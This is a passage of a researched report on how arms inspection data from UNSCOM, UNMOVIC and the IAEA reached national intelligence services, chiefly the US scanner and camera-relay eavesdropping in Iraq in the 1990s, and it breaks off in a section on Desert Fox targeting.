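# Leakage of arms control inspection data to national intelligence services

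## What do arms inspectors learn, and who is entitled to see it?

Arms inspectors are experts whom an international organisation sends into a country to check whether its government is keeping a disarmament agreement or obeying a United Nations disarmament order. They enter weapons plants, question scientists, and carry away samples and documents. Intelligence services want much of this material, and they belong to the governments on which inspection organisations depend for staff, equipment and information. Inspection data can therefore reach a service that has no right to it, and that service might use it to plan sabotage, an assassination or an air strike.

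The two main disputes over inspections and spying involve Iraq and Iran. In the 1990s, United States intelligence reportedly used a UN inspection body to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of passing Iranian secrets to Israel and the United States. An international body that checked compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence would face the same problem, since its inspectors would handle secrets of commercial and military value.

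### The inspection bodies

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Its inspectors had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and then monitor Iraqi industry to prevent Iraq from rebuilding them. UNSCOM reported to the Security Council. According to the UN's outline of the commission's history, UNSCOM had carried out more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998, and more than a thousand people from over 40 countries served on its teams.

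In December 1999, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had much the same mandate. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), the chairman reported to the Council every three months, and the staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq only from November 2002 to March 2003, when the approaching American-led invasion forced them out.

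The IAEA is a permanent organisation, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to it, and its inspectors check that none of the material goes into bombs. Its Director General reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, which can refer violations to the Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Its inspectors verify that member states destroy their chemical weapons and visit chemical factories to check that nobody is making new ones. They report through a Director-General to an Executive Council of 41 member states.

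### What inspectors hold

Most inspections start from a declaration, the inspected state's account of its sites, materials and past programmes. Iraq had to file full histories of its weapons programmes and, twice a year, report on every site with equipment that could be used for both civilian and military purposes. A hostile intelligence service that obtained these declarations could compare them with its own files and find plants it had missed. The declarations may also contain far more information than inspectors need. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the closing chapter of the commission's history of its work, describes a "vacuum cleaner" habit of collecting everything just in case, and acknowledges that inspectors never used much of what they gathered.

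Inspectors also hold site plans, coordinates and photographs. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC used images taken by satellites, surveillance aircraft and helicopters to learn the layout and dimensions of a site and to infer the purpose of each building. Inspectors then visited the site to settle what the images left unclear. Someone planning an air strike or a sabotage operation could learn from such a file what happens in which building, which is otherwise hard to find out. Iraq had made its chemical munitions by slightly modifying conventional ones, so the inspectors held that they needed access to every establishment that produced arms or components. Their files therefore also described parts of Iraq's ordinary defence industry, which no resolution had outlawed.

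The names inspectors collect may matter more than what they learn about buildings. Inspectors interviewed Iraqi scientists and engineers at length, recording many of the conversations, and so learned who had worked on what. A hostile service could use this information to recruit, frighten or kill these people. It would also show where a programme lacked expertise. UNMOVIC concluded that a shortage of qualified scientists and engineers had held back Iraq's chemical weapons work so much that Iraq had to import chemicals its own plants should have produced. Interviewers also had to phrase questions carefully, because a scientist who accidentally embarrassed the regime could be in danger.

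Remote monitoring uses cameras and sensors that stay at a site and send data to the inspectors. At Iraqi sites, the cameras showed vehicles coming and going, which gave some idea of how busy a plant was. They were also useful when Iraq moved equipment out of factories because it expected an air strike. Anyone planning such a strike would want to know about those moves and when buildings are empty.

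Samples may reveal more than the host expects. In North Korea in 1992, officials readily let IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. "They didn't know what we could learn," a participant recalls in an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The plutonium that North Korea had declared did not match what the inspectors found in the waste. Stored samples can also reveal more as methods improve. Inspectors took biological samples in Iraq in 1991 that could not be analysed at the time because disinfectant had contaminated them. With better methods, the same samples later tested positive for the anthrax strain in Iraq's weapons programme. Anyone who obtained part of a sample, or the raw laboratory data, could study a state's production methods for years afterwards, or copy them. The United Nations (2006) at first published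 only a summary of UNMOVIC's history, partly because the full text contained information that could help others build such weapons.

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC also identified more than 200 foreign suppliers of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes and about 80 branches of foreign banks that had handled the payments. Their specialists copied data from Iraqi computers. An intelligence service with a list of suppliers could cut off deliveries or tamper with them.

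Inspectors' presence in a country can be useful to intelligence services, apart from the data they collect. In May 1991 Iraq and the UN exchanged letters that gave UNSCOM the right to move about the country without notice, bring in equipment freely, install observation devices at any site it chose, and communicate by radio and satellite without restriction. An intelligence service would want much the same rights. A satellite can photograph a guarded compound, but short-range radio signals fade quickly, and a receiver a few streets away may pick up conversations that a satellite can't. Much of UNSCOM's staff and equipment came from governments that ran intelligence services. By the UN's estimate, member states lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice what the commission spent in cash, and their governments lent and paid nearly all the inspectors.

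### Why inspectors need intelligence

Inspectors who visit only declared sites are unlikely to find a weapons plant that a government has left off its declaration. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when Iraq, a party to the non-proliferation treaty, was found to have run a secret nuclear weapons programme. For twenty years the agency's inspectors had mostly checked declared material at declared facilities. The agency had the right to demand special inspections, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* (1992) counted only about half a dozen in two decades, all to recheck the amount of fuel in a reactor or a store. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, proposed that inspectors who had intelligence information should be able to demand access anywhere in a country.

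Intelligence and satellite images pointed to sites that North Korea had not opened, and early in 1993 the IAEA's staff showed the Board information from other governments to support a request for a special inspection. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* treats the use of this information as more important than the request itself. Until then, the Board had held that the staff should not use information that some states could not provide, which in practice ruled out anything from a spy satellite.

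*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) recounts that American intelligence revealed in 2009 that Iran had secretly built an enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran later changed its account of the plant's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that this made the IAEA suspect Iran had meant to keep the plant undeclared until foreign intelligence services scared Iran into disclosing it.

The record from Iraq is more mixed. UNMOVIC found that governments' information was invaluable in the first years. In one case, Iraq had to admit more about its biological programme after a government supplied data on imports of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Other tips were stale or false. The best-known failure involved an Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball", whose claims about biological weapons misled several governments. After about a year of routine work, the inspectors knew most sites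 better than their informants did, and UNMOVIC concluded that inspections on the ground gave more timely and accurate information than outside sources. But inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere at any time. The IAEA has much narrower rights in the states it inspects, so it probably depends more on being told where to look.

According to a critique of this dependence in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow foreign-policy journal, almost all the Board's findings that a state had broken its obligations were based on information from third parties. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats began calling the IAEA's system "intelligence-driven". He says they worried that bad information could give the United States and its allies cover to interfere elsewhere. Hibbs himself thinks the agency had sound reasons to use third-party information, provided that it vets and guards it well.

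Inspectors also depend for tips on the intelligence services they must keep at a distance. Paul Hatt, a British defence official who served for about three years as an UNSCOM commissioner, calls intelligence "clearly vital" to inspection work. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), he warns that national services will always begrudge sharing it, and that analysts who join an inspection body will keep links to their old employers. He thinks those links can help by bringing in fresh information, and he advises the body to pay the analysts itself so that they know for whom they work. But inspection data can also leak through these links, because a service that supplies a tip naturally wants to hear whether it was right, and the answer is inspection data. UNMOVIC therefore adopted a one-way rule that let governments give it intelligence but gave them none in return, and accepted that it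 might receive fewer tips as a result.

### Who may read the results

Inspectors work for organisations whose members are governments, so governments are legally entitled to see what they find. UNSCOM's chairman sent written reports to the Security Council and briefed it several times a year. According to *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector's essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the teams of 2002 and 2003 followed up leads from national governments and regularly sent their findings to the Council. UNSCOM also had about twenty commissioners of different nationalities, who advised the chairman. They served as individuals, but most echoed their countries' views, and several took part in inspections. Hatt worked for the commission from a desk inside the British defence ministry.

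The IAEA shares its reports more widely still. When the IAEA (2011) sent a report on Iran to its 35 governors and the Security Council on 8 November 2011, it restricted circulation to its member states unless the Board decided otherwise. Well over a hundred governments, most of which have an intelligence service, could still see it. Later reports are easier to get. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is marked "For official use only", but anyone can read it on the agency's website. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) has the same marking and is public on Iran Watch, a site that follows Iran's weapons programmes.

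Because IAEA reports circulate this widely, an Israeli or American official can know what one contains without anyone having broken a rule, which makes "leak" hard to define. Governments also pass on information they lawfully hold, and UNMOVIC lists leaks to the media by member states among the pressures an inspection body must learn to handle. But the reports are summaries. Under confidentiality rules, floor plans, interview notes and raw laboratory results should stay with the inspectors, so an accusation carries more weight when it concerns such details.

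### Four routes to an intelligence service

Inspection can feed an intelligence service in four ways, which differ in who acts and whether they have permission.

- Authorised sharing: the inspection body gives data to member states under its own rules, as the IAEA did with its report of November 2011.
- Leak: an insider passes on inspection data without authority, as an inspector would who copied a site plan for the service back home.
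- Collection under cover: a service uses the inspectors' access, staff or equipment to gather intelligence of its own, as the United States reportedly did when it eavesdropped through UNSCOM.
- Intrusion: an outsider steals data from the inspection body by hacking or bugging, which is what the UN inspectors feared from Iraq when they swept their Baghdad offices for microphones.

Intelligence services that use inspections as cover can collect material that the inspection body never had, so securing the body's files would not prevent this. How an inspection body protects its information also depends on whom it wants to keep out. The UN inspectors encrypted some of their messages between Baghdad and New York with a system that a member state had helped to provide. They knew that a few countries could probably break the encryption with some effort, but accepted this because their priority was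 to keep Iraq from reading the messages.

Some cases do not fit one heading. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, said to come from Iran, with calculations of the yield of a nuclear weapon. AP said that officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had provided it. Hibbs thought that the IAEA had probably seen the document already, and he called its publication a leak. But if the officials got it from their own intelligence service, no inspection data had left the IAEA. In other cases there is too little evidence to choose a heading. Neither UN commission in Iraq kept a complete register of its papers, and UNMOVIC admits that some documents "were lost, misplaced or stolen" but cannot say how many fall into each category.

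## How did United States intelligence use UNSCOM?

American intelligence services listened to Iraqi communications through UNSCOM in two ways. In one operation, inspectors carried radio scanners into Iraq with their chairman's approval and gave the recordings to friendly governments to decode. The United States took over this operation in 1998 and confirmed it in January 1999. Two months later, the Washington Post reported another operation, which UNSCOM had not approved. The newspaper said American technicians had hidden antennas in the radio relays that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military traffic. UNSCOM's chairmen said they had known nothing about it, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the report.

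Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, chaired UNSCOM from 1991 until the summer of 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded him. Charles Duelfer, an American, was deputy to both. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined the staff in September 1991, thought up the scanner operation and resigned in August 1998. Much of what the public knows about the spying comes from Ritter, whose accounts have not always been consistent.

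### What UNSCOM borrowed

UNSCOM began without any intelligence staff. In an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (1998), two months after he resigned, Ritter said that the commission's operations officer, an American colonel, had hired him to build a small unit to sort the information governments sent. The unit needed people who could read photographs from spy planes, and the UN employed none. UNSCOM recruited them from governments because the people who do this for a living work there, mostly in intelligence, as Ritter pointed out in his full interview for the Frontline documentary *Spying on Saddam*.

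The most important loan of equipment was the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane that began flying over Iraq for UNSCOM in August 1991. UNSCOM chose the targets and sent them to the State Department, which passed them to the Pentagon. The US Air Force flew the missions from Taif in Saudi Arabia, and the United States paid the whole cost. The film went to Washington, where American analysts studied it before UNSCOM received prints and written reports in New York. The analysts also learned from UNSCOM's target lists where the inspectors were looking. Later UNSCOM obtained the rolls of film too, so that its own interpreters from other countries could examine them.

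Inspectors on their way to Iraq stopped in Bahrain, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had set up an office called Gateway. There they received secret briefings and saw satellite pictures, which the Americans took back afterwards. Ritter says only Americans could see the pictures until UNSCOM's staff threatened to close Gateway. Gateway's staff also helped debrief teams leaving Iraq. The results went to the four governments, whose analysts then sent their conclusions to UNSCOM. Iraq almost certainly knew about the arrangement, because its embassy stood across a lagoon from the office.

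UN rules barred inspectors from seeking or accepting instructions from any government. Inspectors on loan also signed an agreement that what they learned belonged to UNSCOM and that they would not report home without the chairman's permission. According to Ritter, Ekeus knew that a missile expert on a government payroll could not refuse to talk to his employer. Ekeus therefore asked governments to be open about what they wanted, and approved some reporting within limits he set. Ritter thought this naive, and said that every inspector provided by a government also briefed that government privately. He also claimed that Russian inspectors met officials from their embassy in Baghdad, who passed the information to Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. That claim needs some caution because it seems to rest partly on security reports from the United States and Britain, which were at odds with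 Russia over Iraq.

During one of the first controversial inspections, in 1991, the American team leaders reported their findings straight to Washington. Ekeus told Gellman (1999), the Washington Post reporter who broke much of the spying story, that he had "reacted very strongly against that, and we stopped it". This is Ekeus's brief recollection eight years later, and Gellman does not name the inspection. But it fits Ritter's description of that first year, when the United States supplied the pictures, proposed the size and make-up of the team, and was almost running some inspections. Ritter says that from 1992 UNSCOM insisted on planning inspections itself.

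American intelligence officers continued to help with the planning. The CIA housed a cell of CIA and Pentagon staff to support UNSCOM's inspections, and some of its members came from the branch that carries out covert action, including coups. Ritter says that Ekeus knew this and that nobody talked about it. The Pentagon paid Ritter's salary from July 1995 because UN staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from hiring him, and UNSCOM had to ask Washington every six months to extend his contract. David Kay, an American who led some of the first nuclear inspections, told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that this help had always been "a bargain with the devil". He expected intelligence agencies to decide sooner or later, often for legitimate reasons, that they had to use the access for their own missions.

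### The scanner operation

In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, fled to Jordan and told his questioners how Iraq was hiding its weapons. *Time* reported that he named the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization as the units in charge of concealment. These units also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Inspectors listening for orders to move missile parts would therefore also hear Saddam's bodyguards, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him.

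Ritter wanted Israel's help. He says that Israel had been giving Washington reports on Iraq in the hope that they would reach UNSCOM. American rules did not let officials pass on another country's intelligence unless their own sources confirmed it, so the reports accumulated. Ekeus resisted direct contact with Israel for years because he feared the political damage if it became public. In October 1994 he let Ritter fly there with a Russian and a German colleague. Ritter made a proposal to the head of Israeli military intelligence, but has declined to say exactly what he asked for. Two months later the Israelis turned down some of his requests as too dangerous, but agreed to help plan operations and to study U-2 film, which UNSCOM took to Israel with American permission. Close cooperation began in July 1995.

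*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article, gives the fullest account of what came next. During a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter proposed that Israeli intelligence provide scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. The scanners were commercial models that could receive all frequencies. Ekeus approved these "special collection missions" in 1996. Ritter maintains that UNSCOM's lawyer checked everything Ekeus authorised against the Security Council's resolutions.

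The recordings were one part of a campaign that Ritter called "Shake the Tree". His team would arrive at a sensitive site without warning to provoke the Iraqis into moving whatever they were hiding. A U-2 photographed vehicles leaving. On the ground, inspectors noted number plates and when an Iraqi officer picked up a radio, while the scanners recorded the radio traffic. Analysts then matched a call from one place with a reaction at another, and so worked out which people and units took part in the concealment.

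The inspectors soon mapped the frequencies that the security forces used. They intercepted warnings to weapons sites that a team was coming, and orders to hide forbidden material. They could not act on these messages at the time, because someone had to carry the tapes by hand to centres in Britain, Israel or the United States, where specialists decoded and translated them. The intercepts did help UNSCOM understand how Iraq hid such material. Ekeus says that early in 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the same units protected both the weapons and Saddam, so the search might produce information useful for tracking him. Lippman and Gellman do not report that he mentioned the scanners.

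By the end of 1997 the operation was in trouble. Time reported that inspectors carried the equipment in backpacks, and that Butler and his colleagues feared what would happen if the Iraqis searched one. The British had also tired of working through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of which was useless.

In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the scanners with automatic monitors, which Lippman and Gellman describe as "black boxes". These followed only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American service that intercepts foreign communications. The signals went to a satellite link in a neighbouring country and on to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation. According to Time, officers of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team to install the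 devices, which looked like harmless objects.

Until then UNSCOM had decided what to record, and Israel's decoding unit had given it complete transcripts. Now the NSA chose the frequencies, did the decoding and decided how much UNSCOM would get back. It returned partial transcripts, and Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the intercepted material. American officials said that they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. UNSCOM couldn't check this. Some of its officials suspected that the NSA was delaying the transcripts to hide how good the system was. Their suspicions grew so strong that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at Fort Meade.

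Ritter lost his access under the new arrangement. American officials cited his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Ritter replied that both UNSCOM's chairman and the US government had approved his work with Israel. When he resigned, he accused the United States of cutting off intelligence that UNSCOM needed. American officials answered that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM.

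The takeover itself also has two explanations. American officials said that the chairmen feared for the inspectors' lives if Iraq found the portable equipment. Ritter says that Washington pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw because it wanted sole control of the intelligence collected. In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), a Village Voice article, he adds that the British left because the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. A British intelligence officer told the same reporters that another reason was British resentment of the NSA for breaking a UN code that British and French peacekeepers used in Bosnia. Concern for the inspectors' safety, British fatigue and American interest in control could all have played a part, since each would have favored an American takeover.

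Ritter also told the Village Voice that UNSCOM sent an Australian specialist to Baghdad in July 1998 to operate the equipment. He said the Americans wanted a foreigner with an American security clearance for the job. According to Ritter, the Australian told him privately a few weeks later that he was collecting a very large volume of data without ever hearing whether it was useful, and that in his experience this was a massive intelligence operation outside UNSCOM's proper work. Ritter is the only public source for this account, which is hard to reconcile with Time's description of devices that needed no operator.

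Evidence for the scanner operation is strong. The Washington Post published "Arms Inspectors Shake the Tree" on 12 October 1998 (reproduced in Mylroie (1998), *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons*), but agreed that autumn to leave out details of sources and methods after officials said that these would harm national security. On 6 January 1999 the Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam's security services. American officials, who until then had denied using such intelligence for American purposes, confirmed the operation the next day and released many of the details that the Post had held back. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration said that it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request and that UN resolutions called for governments to help with intelligence.

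Officials confirmed the operation to rebut a worse charge, that the United States had used UNSCOM to bring Saddam down, so their version of the details carries less weight than their admission that it took place. Butler categorically denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States. Press accounts disagree about who supplied and installed the equipment. Lippman and Gellman trace the scanners to Ritter's proposal to Israel, while Frontline's narrator says that the CIA provided the listening devices. Vest and Madsen point out that the New York Times said a single CIA spy installed the 1998 equipment, Time said the Defense Intelligence Agency did, and the Wall Street Journal wrote of a device from the NSA. Vest and Madsen themselves suspect a joint CIA and NSA unit that specialises in close-range eavesdropping. It is also unclear when the operation ended. Time says that the devices left Iraq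 in the baggage when the UN pulled out in December 1998, but Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the monitoring had continued.

US officials said in their defence that anything the United States learned for itself was a by-product. One high-ranking official called it "a kind of windfall" that came about because the men who thwarted the inspectors also belonged to Saddam's inner circle. Another asked Time whether his colleagues should have put their fingers in their ears. This defence is reasonable for 1996 and 1997, when UNSCOM ran the collection and any listener would have overheard the bodyguards. It is weaker for the months after March 1998, when a US agency picked the frequencies and could pick them for its own purposes, and only that agency knew what it had held back. Officials conceded that the intelligence included details of possible bombing targets, though they called it moderately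 helpful.

UNSCOM's own staff had accepted some of this from the beginning. Ritter told the Yale interviewer that he had to learn the Special Republican Guard's normal routine before he could show how it hid weapons. He had discussed his findings with Israeli, American and British experts, and he thought it naive to doubt that the information was valuable to them. Iraq complained to the Security Council that inspectors had studied maps of unit movements, methods of encryption and telephone networks. Ritter answered that he had done all of that and more to find weapons. He kept the detailed reports out of UNSCOM's general files and showed them only to the chairman, because he expected French colleagues to tell their government. Ekeus had approved the exchanges with the three governments, so this sharing was authorised, though the Iraqi government would have seen little difference between it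 and espionage.

### The camera relay

UNSCOM's remote monitoring system began in May 1993 and grew to cover more than 300 sites. At first the cameras recorded onto tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes and change the batteries. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, so that inspectors could watch distant sites almost live. The signals were too weak to reach Baghdad directly, so repeater stations along the route received them and retransmitted them at higher strength. The United States offered to build the system.

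Gellman reported on 2 March 1999 that the American technicians who installed and maintained UNSCOM's relay stations were intelligence operatives, and that antennas hidden in the stations could pick up microwave transmissions. The Americans had placed some of the stations near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications network. The army used microwave links between towers to connect commanders with their infantry and armoured units. Such a link sends a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next. Very little of it reaches an aircraft or satellite overhead, so an eavesdropper does best with a receiver on the ground close to the beam. UNSCOM's stations had to stand in such places, and a relay on a tower gave the Iraqis no obvious reason for suspicion.

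According to Gellman's sources, the main designer was an engineer from US military intelligence, who made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq with his team between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that its director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, clashed with him several times. Washington eventually recalled Moore. The sources also said that at least two other technicians whom the US government lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service. The Post withheld all three operatives' names at the government's request.

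American officials wanted a separate channel even though the scanners were already producing recordings. One told Gellman that the concern was "protecting our independence of access" to Iraqi military communications, since a multinational body might stop operating as it had. They also considered how exposure of the operation would affect arms control, and judged that the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery unlikely. They decided not to tell Ekeus or, later, Butler. According to Gellman's sources in Washington, the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that he could help keep UNSCOM's headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

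The intercepts had little to do with forbidden weapons. An American official with direct knowledge called them ordinary military communications, useful as pieces of a larger mosaic. An UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. The defence that the intelligence was a windfall from inspections therefore does not fit the relay. If Gellman's account is right, the United States built the system to collect material that UNSCOM had no use for and no mandate to gather.

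Several people noticed the signals. UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever a U-2 flew over, but could not find their source. A station that stored its recordings and sent them up to a passing plane would produce this pattern, though Gellman does not say this is how the relays worked. An Iranian agent also noticed encrypted transmissions, and told Tehran he guessed the Americans were running an eavesdropping operation out of the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted his message, and in May 1997 its eavesdropping agency, GCHQ, asked the NSA for an explanation. The NSA gave none, according to Gellman's sources, one of whom said, "We don't tell the British everything". By this account, a hostile government suspected the operation almost two years before the public heard of it, while UNSCOM's chairmen still knew nothing.

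### How far to believe the relay report

No US government official has confirmed the claim in Gellman's article on the record. It is based on accounts from unnamed government employees and on documents about a classified operation, which the Post described but did not print. The Post also did not show any of the equipment, and Gellman's sources said the hidden system had been abandoned before UNSCOM left Iraq.

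The US government moved from denying espionage to refusing to comment on it. At a briefing on 7 January 1999, a high-ranking official said that the United States had not put people on UN teams as its agents. As late as 23 February, a State Department spokesman called charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM "unfathomable" except as propaganda for Saddam. A few days later Gellman put his findings to the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, and all four declined to repeat a categorical denial. James Rubin, the State Department's chief spokesman, said that he could neither confirm nor deny any espionage, and that Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported the same refusal to comment after publication. Governments often refuse to comment on intelligence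 allegations whether or not they are true, but this refusal is more telling than usual because officials had issued flat denials until they learned what the Post had.

Ekeus raised a technical objection. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood in the open in Iraqi hands, and that Iraqi counterintelligence officers were "dismantling these stations all the time" and would have seen anything that did not belong there. The objection is serious because Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years and would have gained a great deal from producing a hidden antenna. But relay stations consist of antennas and electronics, and the Americans had built them all, so an Iraqi technician would have needed to know what one without hidden equipment looked like inside.

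By the end of April Ekeus no longer spoke as if the story were false. In the Frontline broadcast he called the operation wrong and "a fatal lack of judgment of those who ordered" it. The broadcast does not include a reason for his change of mind. Butler said only that if the operation had happened, it was wrong, because it damaged UNSCOM's claim to be doing disarmament fairly. Associates quoted him as saying more bluntly in private that if the story proved true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, also denied knowing of the operation.

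The relay operation probably took place much as Gellman described it. In January he and a colleague had reported the scanner operation largely from unnamed officials, and Washington confirmed it, which makes his March article more credible. Some details in that article, such as Moore's quarrels and recall, could also be checked. The government's request to withhold three names suggests that those people were real intelligence officers, although it does not prove that they hid antennas. The claim about Duelfer is less certain because it depends on sources who may have heard it second-hand.

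In the Frontline interview, Ritter recalled coming across activity under UNSCOM's auspices that he took to be American intelligence collection without Ekeus's knowledge. He went to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer said he couldn't talk about it and warned him that he would be in trouble with the FBI if he kept digging. Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum setting out his concerns. He did not go to Ekeus, explaining that he was an American "above all else". If his story and Gellman's are both true, at least two Americans on UNSCOM's staff kept the chairman from learning that something was wrong.

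But the two accounts may not be independent. Frontline introduces the camera relay as one of Ritter's stories first revealed by the Washington Post, so he may have been among Gellman's sources. Ritter also refused to confirm or deny the report, and conceded that he "could have been all wrong". A week before the article appeared, Vest and Madsen quoted him insisting that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad without his knowledge. That claim doesn't fit well with the warning he says he got from Duelfer.

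Ritter had earlier been misleading, or at least guarded, about the scanners. In October 1998 the Yale interviewer asked about his remark to an Israeli newspaper about breaking a code with Israel's help. Ritter called it a figure of speech, said that no cryptography was involved, and declined to discuss UNSCOM's methods. Less than three months later the Post reported that an Israeli unit had been decrypting UNSCOM's recordings. He was probably protecting an operation that he still considered secret. His later accusations may reflect the same habit, as well as his anger at a government that had investigated him for espionage.

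Ritter also alleges that nine members of an UNSCOM team in June 1996 came from the CIA's covert action branch. That month, the team was demanding entry to Special Republican Guard sites while the CIA was backing a coup that relied on Special Republican Guard officers. Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the plot, and an Iraqi told Ritter that his team was being used to support it. Ritter protested at the time. He later thought the Iraqis might have known something about his team that he did not, but he concedes that he has no direct evidence. The nine did the communications and logistics work UNSCOM had asked for. The timing would have looked sinister to any Iraqi officer who knew of the coup, even if it was a coincidence.

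Memoirs by the people involved have not settled much. The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq*, a review of Ritter's first book, *Endgame*, criticises him for leaving out his best material. A later book, *Iraq Confidential*, goes further, alleging that the CIA manipulated and sabotaged the inspections to serve American foreign policy, according to the summary in Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005). Publishers Weekly's *The Greatest Threat*, a review of Butler's memoir, describes the book as containing a stern rebuttal of Ritter's claim that UNSCOM funnelled intelligence to the United States. Ekeus also returned to the subject in a memoir, and the table of contents in Ekéus (2022), *Iraq Disarmed*, lists sections headed "My American Spy" and "New Reports of Espionage". Ritter's memorandum to Duelfer is the document most likely to test the story, because it would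 show what Ritter suspected and when.

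## What did the spying cost, and what did the United Nations change?

Inspections in Iraq had already stopped when newspapers reported the American spying, but the reports made it much harder to bring UNSCOM back. Its replacement, UNMOVIC, had new rules on staff, equipment and intelligence. Some experts thought the one-way rule, under which governments gave UNMOVIC intelligence but received none in return, went too far.

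### How the inspections ended

On 5 August 1998 Iraq's leadership announced that it would stop cooperating with UNSCOM's search for weapons, but it let the monitoring of factories continue until 31 October. Butler briefly pulled his staff out of Baghdad that autumn. UNMOVIC recounts that they destroyed the hard drives they could not remove from their computers, and had to repair or replace the machines when they returned.

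On 14 November, under threat of air strikes, Iraq promised full cooperation. Butler reported in mid-December that Iraq had broken the promise. The inspectors left on 16 December, and that night American and British forces began Operation Desert Fox, four days of strikes with cruise missiles and aircraft.

According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the two governments had ordered the attack on 13 December because they expected a negative report. Critics accused Butler of writing what the Americans wanted. In a statement recorded by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he answered that the report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts and "danced to no one's tune". The early order suggests that Washington had already made up its mind, but it does not show that anyone told Butler what to write.

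The reports of American spying began on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the inspectors left. Ritter's remarks about Israel's help and the Washington Post's first article on "Shake the Tree" had come out by October 1998. These disclosures may have hardened Iraq's position before it stopped the monitoring, but by then Iraq had been blocking inspections for more than two months.

Iraq's suspicions go back much further and may have mattered more than anything in the press. EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes* says that Saddam restricted the inspectors because he believed some of the Americans among them were spies. Saddam was partly right. Iraq complained of spying several times before 1999 and for a while banned American inspectors. But it had obstructed inspectors since 1991, five years before anyone carried a scanner into Baghdad. It also had other grievances, above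 all the economic sanctions, which it said the inspections served to prolong. The spying probably made an already bad relationship worse.

Contemporaries disagreed about what had destroyed UNSCOM. Vest and Madsen (1999) blamed the revelations of spying. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) blamed Desert Fox, and so did Ritter, who said that with the attack "the U.S. killed UNSCOM". The timing supports the second view, because senior American officials were already saying as the bombing began that they could hardly imagine Saddam letting the inspectors return. Vest and Madsen do have a point about UNSCOM as an organisation. The Security Council could have sent it back once tempers had cooled, but after the revelations of January 1999 few governments outside Washington and London would have defended doing so.

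### Did inspection data guide the bombs?

The most serious charge is that the United States used what it had learned through UNSCOM to choose its targets in December 1998. The main source is William Arkin, an independent defence analyst who studied the target list and was in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. In his 1999 Washington Post article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, he wrote that the mission folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings and offices became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used.

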